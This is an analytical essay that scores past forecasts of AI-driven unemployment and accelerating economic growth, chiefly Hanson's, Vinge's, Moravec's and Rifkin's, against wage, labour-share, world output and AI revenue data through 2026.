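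Median pay can also mislead when many people lose their jobs at once. In the second quarter of 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the number of full-time employees fell from 117 million to 104 million, and real median pay jumped 7%. The people who lost their jobs were mostly low-paid, so the median among those still working rose even though hardly anyone had got a raise. If machines replaced low-paid workers first, wages could appear to rise in the same way just as job losses began.

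### Pay has lagged output

Rising pay alone is weak evidence for Hanson's model. The simplest version of the model implies that pay rises as fast as output per person in the years before the transition, so a better test is whether it has. If it had, labour's share of income would also have stayed constant.

In the United States, output per person grew by about half between 1998 and 2025, while real median pay grew by 17%. Part of the gap arises because pay is adjusted for consumer prices, which have risen faster than the prices of everything the economy produces. Adjusted for the latter, median pay grew by about 25%. Highly paid workers also got bigger raises than the median worker. The simple model has only one wage, so a change in how pay is divided among workers is not evidence against it.

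But labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming also fell, from about 63% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is a drop of one seventh. The simplest model does not fit this drop. Hanson's job-by-job version fits better, because in it labour's share falls in proportion to the fraction of job types that people still do. If automation caused the whole drop, machines would have taken over about a seventh of the job types that people did in 2000.

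The drop in labour's share of income fits the model, but it also has several other possible causes. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that about a third of the decline up to then came from how statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed, who don't report which part of their income is pay. They thought the most plausible explanation for much of the rest was that labour-intensive production had moved abroad. David Autor and four other economists pointed instead to "superstar" firms, which pay out a smaller part of their revenue in wages than their competitors do. Labour's share can fall as these firms win customers, even if no firm replaces workers with machines.

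Evidence from other countries also counts against automation as the main cause. In 2020, Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton compared major economies after removing housing and the self-employed from each country's figures in the same way. They found that labour's share had stayed fairly stable everywhere except in the United States, even though computers got cheaper in all of these countries and German factories use more robots per worker than American ones.

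Company spending on computers supports the same conclusion. If computers had taken people's jobs as they do in Hanson's model, the lost wages would have gone to whoever owned the computers. Yet business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. That is small compared with a nine-point fall in labour's share, so a large part of the lost wages probably went to other kinds of capital or to profits.

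Research on industrial robots gives mixed results. *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) describes two studies covering roughly 1990 to 2007. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised both productivity and wages. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local areas in the United States and estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers cut wages by 0.25% to 0.5% and the share of people with a job by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

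Both results could be right. A worker who loses a job to a robot and takes a worse one in another industry drops out of the industry comparison but still counts in the local one. But the local comparison misses benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper cars. Either way, US employers added only about one robot per 1,000 workers over that period, so robots can explain very little of the gap between pay and output.

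### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Chatbots reached offices much faster than robots reached factories. The most detailed US evidence on the effects of chatbots comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same group of firms, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model might be able to do, and split them into five equal groups.

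Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the other three fifths. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations.

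Employers mostly opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs weren't more likely than others to leave or be fired. The decline was concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on Claude usage, people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly work alongside it. AI is a substitute for workers in the first group and a complement to them in the second, and this difference is the best evidence in the study that AI contributed to the decline.

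The comparison with older workers also rules out some other causes. If higher interest rates had hurt software companies, for example, experienced programmers should have suffered too. But the comparison doesn't rule out a general slowdown in hiring, which hits young people hardest because they are looking for their first jobs. US employers have been hiring and firing less since 2022.

Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so a poor market for new graduates would look much like an effect of AI. Before adjustment, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation went to college halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, with a margin of error from 19 points less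 growth to 3 points more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that adjusting for education might remove part of AI's real effect, since AI may be best at what people learn in college. They describe the gap but don't claim that AI caused it.

The ADP firms aren't typical of the economy either. They are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys. The exposed and unexposed groups had also moved apart during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, but by late 2022 they were back to about where they had been.

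Other studies have found much smaller effects from AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than about 2% on either. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet.

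These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change for them has little effect on an average. The Danish study gives better evidence about cause because it compares people and workplaces that adopted chatbots with similar ones that didn't. But it can miss effects that spread beyond the adopters. If a design studio uses AI to win clients from its rivals, its own staff may do well while the rivals stop hiring. The study's data also end in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

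Call centres are an obvious place to look for job losses because chatbots can answer routine questions. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

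In the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, however, the trade association says that its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its members also do accounting and other back-office work. But both reports could be accurate if companies in rich countries are still moving their remaining calls to cheaper places. The Revelio figures show that the decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but not how much of it the chatbots caused.

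### The verdicts

| Forecast | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: automation of higher and higher-level jobs brings true technological unemployment | None | Untested |
| Hanson, 1994: most people keep working as long as AI falls short of human level | None | Borne out so far |
| Rifkin, 1995: a deep recession | By the 1996 election | Failed |
| Rifkin, 1996: most clerical, bank, shop and factory jobs disappear | About 2001 | Failed |
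| Rifkin, 1996: the factory worker is virtually eliminated | 2020 | Failed |
| Hanson, 1998: wages rise while machines do few jobs | None | Borne out so far |
| Hanson, 1998, simplest model: wages keep pace with output per person | None | Failed in the United States |
| Hanson, 1998: wages fall as fast as computer prices once machines do most jobs | None | Untested |
| Moravec, 1999: machines take over research, engineering, marketing and executive decisions | About 2040 | Open |
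| Moravec, 1999: robots handle all our work | As early as 2050 | Open |

Rifkin made one long-range forecast that looks much better today, although most of the century it covers is still to come. He told Harris that computers would take over much professional work during the twenty-first century, but that no technology of the century could run a day-care centre. Like Hanson's note about janitors and programmers, this implies that the safest jobs are among those with low pay and low status.

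### How a real fall would begin

The fall in wages that Hanson forecast would probably start slowly. Wages fall by about 7% a year in his example of a four-year transition, and by about 14% a year in the slower version with ordinary economic growth. These rates are equivalent to between 2% and 4% a quarter.

Real median pay fell by 2% between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter is too short a period to distinguish the start of Hanson's transition from an ordinary bad quarter. Four consecutive quarters could be enough, because even the gentler version of the transition would leave pay 7% lower after a year. Pay fell by less than 2% over the year to the third quarter.

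Labour's share of income would give a clearer signal. In both versions of the example, people go from doing 75% of job types to 25%, so their share of income falls by two thirds within a few years. In the United States, labour's share took about 25 years to fall by a seventh. A recession can also cut wages, but in Hanson's model output per person keeps growing while wages fall.

Pay might fall first in exposed occupations, but that alone wouldn't confirm the forecast. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two broad futures. In one, cheaper and more capable machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise, which is close to what Hanson expected. In the other, new work replaces old work, and pay shifts between occupations as the skills in demand change. Translators' pay could collapse in either future, so distinguishing the two would require checking whether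 former translators found other work that paid as well.

How long wages keep falling also matters. In Hoon's model, robots that fully replace workers cut the wage at once, and it then stays at the lower level while the economy grows. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling because machines keep getting cheaper. A sharp drop followed by ten flat years would therefore fit Hoon's model better than Hanson's.

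Employers may also avoid cutting pay for as long as they can. In the ADP data, employment fell among young workers in exposed jobs, while base pay hardly changed. Hanson's model assumes that wages adjust freely until everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one, so it leaves out companies that keep their pay scale and stop hiring. The first sign of his transition could therefore be a shortage of entry-level jobs that spreads to older workers, with pay falling later as people who can't find work accept less.

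The latest pay figures by occupation show faint signs of the pattern his model would predict if office work were automated first. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, median pay rose by only 0.5% for managers and professionals, well below inflation, but by nearly 8% for production workers. But pay in office support, which is also highly exposed to AI, kept up with prices. Over the same year, the number of full-time construction and extraction workers fell by 7.5%, although machines could not yet build houses.

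## World output since the 1990s

In Hanson's 1998 model, output surges while wages collapse, so output statistics are a second check on whether the change has begun. They are also a test of his growth-mode forecasts, which included many more dates.

### Growth since 1998

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) adds up world output in two ways. One converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other uses purchasing power, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in India than in Switzerland, and so gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries. Purchasing power is the fairer measure for Hanson's forecasts because the historical data he used value output in much the same way.

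| Period | Yearly growth, purchasing power | Doubling time | Yearly growth, market rates | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 4.2% | 17 years | About 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2008–2017 | 3.3% | 21 years | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2018–2025 | 3.0% | 23 years | 2.6% | 27 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years | 2.6% | 27 years |

The purchasing-power figures up to 2007 come from DBnomics' *World*, a copy of an IMF series. Nearly all the later figures come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The market-rate figure for the first period uses World Bank data.

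The best years were 2004 to 2007, when world output grew by about 5% or more each year. It shrank slightly in 2009, after the financial crisis, and by 2.7% in the pandemic year of 2020. China's growth averaged 8.3% a year from 2008 to 2017 and had slowed to 5% by 2025.

The latest IMF forecast, from October 2026, shows no sign of faster growth. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year but says* (2026), world output grew 3.5% in 2025 and should grow 3.1% in 2026, with an AI boom offsetting the damage from expensive oil. Writing for Xinhua, 耿 and 刘 (2026) add in *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* that blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could take 0.9 percentage points off growth in 2026. Even without that, growth would have been about 4%, which was ordinary twenty years earlier. The IMF expected growth of 3.1% in 2031.

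Slower population growth explains part of the decline. According to FRED's *Population Growth for World*, the world's population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s, about 1.4% in 1998 and about 1% in 2024. Growth in output per person has also slowed, from nearly 3% a year in 1998–2007 to about 2% in 2018–2025.

Faster growth in the richest countries could be an early sign of change even if the world growth rate stayed flat. Their output per person grew by 0.8% a year from 2008 to 2017 and by 1.4% from 2018 to 2025, and the IMF's April forecast for 2026 was 1.6%. In the United States, growth in output per hour of work fell from nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2005 to about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, and has since risen to about 2%.

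### What the fitted curves predicted

Hanson's May 2000 curves can be scored without waiting for a new growth mode, because they also imply how fast the economy should be growing now. In his preferred CES version, growth is a weighted average of farming's rate and industry's. A doubling time of 909 years is a growth rate of 0.08% a year, and one of 6.3 years is 11.0%. With a power of 0.094 and a crossover in 2020, the weight on industry in year *t* is

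weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.094 × 0.1093 × (t − 2020)))

where 0.1093 is the difference between the two growth rates. For 2000 the weight is 0.449, so growth should have been

0.449 × 11.0% + 0.551 × 0.08% = 5.0%.

The same calculation gives 5.5% for 2020 and 5.7% for 2026. The previous rate and these two are continuously compounded, equivalent to 5.1%, 5.7% and 5.9% in official statistics. World growth reached the curve's rate in only five of the 26 years after 2000, and two of those, 2010 and 2021, were rebounds from a slump.

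Hanson's other curve, the sum of four exponentials, predicted about 4.5% a year throughout. For comparison, someone who knew nothing about growth modes could have assumed that the IMF's 1980 to 1997 average of 3.1% would continue.

| | Average growth, 2000–2026 (continuous) | Output in 2026 as a multiple of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| CES curve | 5.3% | 4.0 |
| Sum of exponentials | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| 1980–1997 average continues | 3.1% | 2.2 |
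| IMF figures | 3.5% | 2.5 |

The CES curve put output in 2026 about 63% too high and the sum put it 32% too high, while the no-change forecast was 9% too low. The slumps of 2009 and 2020 don't explain much of the overestimates. Even if output had grown by 3.5% in each of those years and the rebounds had still happened, it would have risen only 2.7-fold since 2000.

The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson because he fitted his curves to De Long's series, which includes that fourfold allowance for better products since 1800. Official statistics leave out this allowance, which adds 0.7 percentage points a year when spread evenly over two centuries. Adding it to the IMF figures raises actual growth to about 4.2% a year and the increase since 2000 to 2.9-fold. Measured against these adjusted figures, the CES curve is 36% too high and the sum is 11% too high.

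By 2000, however, the 15-year term made up nearly all of the sum, so the sum effectively forecast that growth would stay as it was. Its better score is therefore not evidence that history is divided into distinct growth modes. The CES curve was a bolder forecast, with growth still rising, but growth has fallen since the 2000s on either measure. As late as 2004, Hanson wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, but the doubling time has since lengthened.

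The forecast that industry would become the larger part of the economy in 2020 has failed. Even with the allowance for better products, growth from 2018 to 2025 fits a weight on industry of only about a third. If the curve's other settings were right, industry would become the larger part around 2090.

Hanson preferred the CES curve, although the sum had also done better when he tested both on the twentieth century. The choice affects his forecast, because his estimates of about two weeks for the next mode's doubling time came from the CES curve's 6.3-year doubling time for the industrial economy. If the industrial economy instead doubles about every 17 years on De Long's measure, it grew about 54 times as fast as the farming economy, not 144 times. Applying the three past speedups to 17 years gives a next doubling time of between three and a half and 16 weeks. That is still extremely fast,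 but the three estimates no longer agree closely.

Roodman's rival curve has done no better since 2000. Output has doubled about 1.3 times, which by his formula should have raised the growth rate by about 60%. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that people in this debate rarely say how they measure fit. Growth after publication is a better test than any measure of fit, since nobody could have adjusted a curve to match it.

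One explanation for the missing acceleration is that richer people stopped having more children. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that after about 1880 extra output no longer led to more people who could have new ideas, and that growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. On this account, the process Roodman's curve describes had stopped, but AI workers could restart it if extra output went into building more of them.

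### Scoring the dates

Hanson's median date for a new growth mode, about 2025, is the only one of his dates for it that has passed. A doubling time of one to two years means growth of 41% to 100% a year, but world output grew by 3.5% in 2025. Because he gave the change an even chance of happening by then, his Brier score is 0.25. Allowing two more years wouldn't make the date right, since the IMF forecasts growth of 3.4% for 2027.

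| Forecast | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, March 1998: fast growth when the savings trend reaches its limit | About 2150 | Open, but the trend has reversed |
| Hanson, June 1998: output doubles in between one month and four years | About 2048 | Open |
| Hanson, autumn 1998: output doubles every one to two years | Median around 2025 | Failed, Brier score 0.25 |
| Hanson, autumn 1998: output doubles every 18 months once machines can do most jobs | None | Untested |
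| Hanson, May 2000: industry becomes the larger part of the economy | 2020 | Failed |
| Hanson, May and December 2000: output doubles in weeks, or days | By 2100 | Open |
| Hanson, 2004: output doubles in 7 to 16 days | About 2074 | Open |

The June 1998 forecast is the next to expire. Its slowest doubling time, four years, means growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate. The May 2000 paper also lists sample dates, based on the sum of exponentials, for the end of the industrial mode: 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. The first had passed before the paper was written, and the second is six years away.

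Slow growth today is weak evidence about the forecasts for later dates. In Hanson's example of a new growth mode, the economy eventually doubles every two weeks, but the change is not noticeable until 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. The effect is less than a tenth as large in 2040, and growth statistics from 2039 would show nothing unusual. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

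The 2150 forecast is different because Hanson based it on a gradual trend that should be visible by now. His adjusted savings rate was 68% in 1995 and rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year, so it should have reached 74% by 2025. With output growing at 3% a year and population at 1%, as in 2018–2025, investors in his model want a 5% return, which makes the rate 3/5, or 60%. Even the better growth of 2025 gives only about 64%. This calculation uses output per person instead of consumption per person, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least ten points.

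Growth has fallen short of forecasts made in 2004 that it would steadily accelerate. Mark Bahner, a commenter on the economics site Econlib, calculated that extending past acceleration in a straight line would give growth in output per person of about 3.3% a year over the century. Kurzweil's predictions about computers then led him to raise his forecast to 3% a year in the 2000s, 5% in the 2010s, 7% in the 2020s and at least 10% after that. He promised to admit his model was wrong if this didn't happen. Output per person grew by about 2.7% a year in the 2000s and 1.7% in the 2010s. For the 2020s to average 7%, it would have to grow by about 13% a year from 2027 to 2030.

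Von Foerster's formula predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The formula stayed close to the actual population for forty years, giving 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion people. But it gave about 17 billion for 2016, when there were 7.5 billion. In 2000, Hanson cited such formulas as "infamous warnings" against taking a model too literally.

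### A small sector growing at the new rate

Hanson also wrote in his May 2000 paper that, as an early sign, some small part of the economy should be growing at the next mode's pace well before the economy as a whole speeds up, just as scientific journals were already growing at the industrial pace in 1750.

Hanson's candidate for the next growth mode was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. Computing power has kept growing quickly for another quarter of a century without raising world economic growth. Much of the increase came from each dollar buying more computing, while computers remained a small part of total spending. If a country makes twice as many computers at half the price, spending on them stays the same. A sector can come to dominate the economy only if its share of spending rises, so revenue is a better test than processing power.

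By that standard, AI is a much stronger candidate than computer hardware was. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the combined annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts OpenAI's growth in 2025 at 200% to 300% and Anthropic's at about 800%. At those rates, OpenAI doubles in six to eight months and Anthropic in less than four, faster than the one to two years in Hanson's 1998 forecast.

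The sector is still tiny, though. At market exchange rates the IMF expected world output of about $126 trillion in 2026, so

$126 trillion / $100 billion = 1,260, or about 10.3 doublings.

If AI revenue doubled every year from July 2026 while the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year, it would match the rest of the economy in about 2037, or in about 2049 if it doubled every two years. These dates are close to the end of the window Hanson gave in June 1998, but they assume that AI revenue growth doesn't slow.

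Fast-growing sectors nearly always slow down, as Hanson himself pointed out. Sales of personal computers and mobile phones grew very fast for years, until sellers ran out of new customers. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million in revenue. Their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles.

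Suppose AI revenue is tripling every year when it reaches $100 billion, and then slows in this way. If growth falls by a third with each doubling, revenue reaches $6.4 trillion after nine years and is then growing by about 18% a year. If growth falls by half each time, revenue reaches $1.6 trillion after a little over six years and is then growing by 12.5% a year. In either case, revenue would still have to double four to six more times to match today's world output. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept growing much faster than any earlier software company of their size, so the usual pattern may not apply to them.

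Revenue also overstates AI's share of the economy. World output counts only value added, which is a company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies. If AI companies took in $100 billion and spent $70 billion renting computers, their value added would be $30 billion, which is about 12 doublings short of world output instead of 10.3. A broader AI sector would include the computer owners' value added, but adding their whole revenue to the AI companies' would count the $70 billion twice. Some AI revenue also replaces older spending, for example when a firm cancels other software to pay for Claude. But AI may raise output at the firms that use it by much more than they pay for it, and AI companies' revenue doesn't include that extra output.

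Data centre investment is larger. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives figures showing that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 spending at about $410 billion. At that growth rate, their spending would double every 14 months and equal current world output after 7.4 doublings. But investment can't become the whole economy. The world invests about a quarter of its output, so this spending could double only five or six times before it took up all investment.

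The $330 billion increase is a rough measure of AI's effect on total growth so far. It equals about 0.3% of world output in 2025, so it could have added at most about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026, and less if the companies' spending raised prices or drew workers and electricity away from other projects. An effect of that size is large enough for IMF economists to notice but far smaller than a new growth mode would produce.

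The early sign would give little warning if the next mode doubled output in weeks, as Hanson forecast in 2000. If world output is modeled as a simple sum of modes, a business that produced $1 million a year and doubled its output every 2.3 weeks would match the present world economy in 62 weeks. AI revenue is growing far too slowly to be the start of such a mode. The lack of a faster-growing candidate rules out a mode this fast for only about the next year.

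### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for an approaching acceleration. He asked what would have to happen for fast progress in computing to speed up the whole economy. One possibility is that people spend a growing share of their income on the things that improve fastest. Another is that computers and software replace labour so easily that capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Either change would show up in economic data years in advance, and Nordhaus looked for both in data that mostly ended before modern AI. Most of his tests came out negative. The trends that did point towards an acceleration were so slow that it would still be about a century away.

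More recent American figures give a mixed result on four of these signs:

- Capital's share of income has risen, but at the pace of the past 25 years labour's share would take another 150 years to reach zero.
- Productivity growth is faster than in the 2010s but slower than around 2000.
- Computing hardware is still getting cheaper, but not as fast as in the 1990s.
- Investment in computing is rising much faster than the economy, with an increase of about 80% planned by the four companies for 2026.

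Only the last of the four signs has clearly strengthened since Nordhaus wrote, and it depends on a boom that is about three years old. It is also the one companies could reverse most easily, because they can cut next year's spending if customers don't pay enough for what is already built. Productivity growth that stayed above 3% a year would be much better evidence, because it would mean the new machines were raising output and not just absorbing investment.

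## Why the forecasts succeeded or failed

The dates Hanson published after 2004 show which parts of his reasoning he still trusted and which he had replaced. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he guessed that copying a brain was the best chance of getting advanced machine intelligence within a century. He expected fast enough computers and scanners in "a few decades", but thought models of every type of neuron part might take longer. He also gave two new estimates of when the next growth mode would begin. Hunting had lasted nine doublings of output and farming seven, so industry, with ten, was already overdue for a successor. If industry instead lasted 16 doublings, as many as animal brains had gone through, the change would come around 2075.

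The article opens with Hanson expecting a change "more dramatic" than farming or industry. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold. In his last draft, he had written that the change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic". A scorer who uses the published wording therefore holds him to a more confident forecast than the one in his draft.

| Published | Uploads | Human-level AI | Next growth mode |
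|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Likely within about 50 years | Could take centuries | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | Computers and scans ready in a few decades | Best reached within a century by copying a brain | Overdue, or about 2075 |
| 2012 | No date | At least a century | No date |
| 2016 | Cheap "within perhaps a century" | Two to four centuries or more | When uploads are cheap |
| 2019 | No date | At least a century | No date |
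| Early 2020s | Slightly likelier than language models to reach human level first | Median 2150 | Soon after human-level AI |

The 2016 date comes from the publicity for Hanson's *The Age of Em*. In the book, as Slate Star Codex quotes it, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply that the assumptions have roughly a one-in-three chance of holding. In 1994 he had called the upload scenario "rather likely".

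Hanson's dates for AI hardly moved while AI improved quickly. In September 2019, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the current AI boom looked like earlier ones. A few years later, after language models had started writing stories and computer code, he put his median date for human-level AI at 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* and was "pretty sure" it wouldn't arrive in the next thirty years. Since 2023 he has also warned in blog posts that falling birth rates could shrink the economy and stall innovation before human-level AI arrives.

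Robin Hanson bet Matthew Barnett that uploads would come before other human-level AI. In late 2024, 71 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning, on a page by Barnett titled *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. Hanson had also bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. OpenAI reportedly took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 alone.

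Hanson had a good reason for his scepticism. In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, decided that machines were close to human ability, and left graduate school in physics to work on AI. He later wrote that he had been "quite wrong", and he noticed that equally impressive demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. Ignoring such demonstrations worked well for about thirty years, until they came from one general method that kept improving as companies gave it more data and computing power.

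Hanson has defended his reasoning about consequences much more than his dates. At the start of a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he said he wouldn't discuss timing, but he called falling wages in a world of cheap robots "a very robust prediction". The 2008 article gives later dates instead of defending his 2025 median for faster growth.

### Vinge's window

Vinge's 1993 paper gives two deadlines for superhuman intelligence. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, or by 2023. He later cites the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

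The forecast missed its 2023 deadline. OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, and it did better than most people on many exams but still made elementary reasoning mistakes. The forecast was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005, when nothing close to it existed. The end of the forecast window can't be scored yet.

Some people think the singularity has already begun. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that it has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He is sure that if he had seen a few weeks of 2026 news twenty years earlier, he would have recognised the beginning of a singularity.

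That test measures how surprising the news is, whereas Vinge's forecast was about ability. In mathematics, AI may already have the ability he forecast. But in November 2026 no model did any of Epoch AI's tasks to the standard the group expects of its employees, so no machine is yet better than people at intellectual work in general. Vinge also counted people joined so closely to computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman, and a generous scorer might say that a mathematician working with AI already qualifies.

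Vinge's window has four years left and looks much better than Hanson's median of 2150. Vinge based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and cited Moravec. If Vinge's and Moravec's forecasts succeed, they should therefore count as a single success for the hardware argument.

### Skill without understanding

Hanson's 1994 guess that designing intelligence is very hard was probably right about software that people write by hand. His 2008 article mentions Cyc, a database of common sense that people had been filling in, mostly by hand, for 23 years. It held millions of facts but still couldn't learn by reading.

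Hanson left out training. By learning to predict human writing, a language model picks up many of the skills that went into it. Like an upload, it copies people's abilities without anyone having to understand them, but it copies them from what people produce instead of from their brains. Hanson's argument that copying would be easier than designing therefore applied to AI instead of uploads.

The idea of teaching a machine was already available. Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and Hinton had worked on neural networks down the corridor from Moravec. But the networks of 1994 were tiny, and few researchers expected them to learn to write programs or prove theorems. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, thinks a sensible futurist a quarter of a century ago would have bet against seeing either digital intelligence or digitised brains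 in their lifetime.

This explanation has limits. Researchers also had to invent better network designs, and some of the gains in mathematics and programming come from having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, rather than from copying. If doing a whole job requires abilities that people rarely write down, the last steps to human-level AI could still be hard. But uploads lost their advantage once AI could learn skills nobody knew how to program, and this explanation accounts for that more directly than any other.

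Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and he collected their answers in *AI Progress Estimate*. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robots grasping objects. Boi Faltings said that his field, solving problems with many constraints, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

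Hanson extended the typical answer, 5% in twenty years, in a straight line, so the remaining 95% would take 380 years. If the distance covered instead doubled every five years because researchers kept getting faster computers, 5% in 2012 would become 100% in about 2034. Most of the people he asked had noticed no acceleration, which supported the straight line, but by 2016 Henry Kautz was reporting noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years.

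Hanson could have checked his result against other experts. In a survey of four groups from 2012 and 2013, described in AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Enthusiasts may have made that date earlier, but in a 2016 review Open Philanthropy gives 2050 for the most-cited AI scientists in the survey. It also points out that Hanson's sample consisted of people he happened to ask. Hanson knew about such answers and distrusted them. In the 2019 interview he noted that researchers gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He argued that people who think about distant things in the abstract trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details.

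### Hardware told more about AI than about uploading

Moravec and Vinge expected machine intelligence soon after computers matched the brain's power. Hanson's 2008 article called that scenario interesting but unlikely to happen soon. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, extrapolating from hardware probably wouldn't work, because software seemed to be a substantial bottleneck.

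In about 2017, $1,000 bought the computing power that Moravec had estimated in 1988 for a brain, and AI began to do a wide range of intellectual work in the early 2020s. That is a good match for a method that ignored software. One reason is that better hardware led to better software. Researchers could try larger networks and run more experiments, and many ideas that had failed on small machines worked on big ones.

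But the match is partly a coincidence, because Moravec's calculation was about running a mind and said nothing about training one. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. A computer with the power Moravec gave a brain in 1998, 10^14 operations a second, would have needed

3 × 10^23 / 10^14 = 3 billion seconds, or about 100 years.

OpenAI used thousands of chips at once to finish much sooner. Moravec's argument doesn't include how many brains' worth of computing a company would rent or for how long, and a different amount or duration would have moved the date by years.

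Robots are also evidence against basing forecasts on hardware. Moravec's first two generations of robots had all the computing he thought they needed, and they still failed. Uploading the worm also failed, though computers have been fast enough for it since the 1980s. Hardware determines the earliest date a technology could arrive, and the technology can arrive close to that date only if everything else is ready.

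The other main ingredient for language models was data, and by 2020 people had put trillions of words online for their own reasons, in a form any computer could read. Brain scans aren't a by-product of daily life, so researchers have to slice, stain, photograph and correct every cubic millimetre. This difference explains better than computing power why language models arrived and brain uploads didn't, but hardly anybody in the 1990s compared the two kinds of data. Merkle did estimate the cost of scanning, though far too optimistically.

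### Money followed results

Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and a tiny fraction of that on brain mapping. Uploads might be further along if investors had put more money into brain mapping, and Schons's estimates for small brains suggest that even a modest sum could help substantially.

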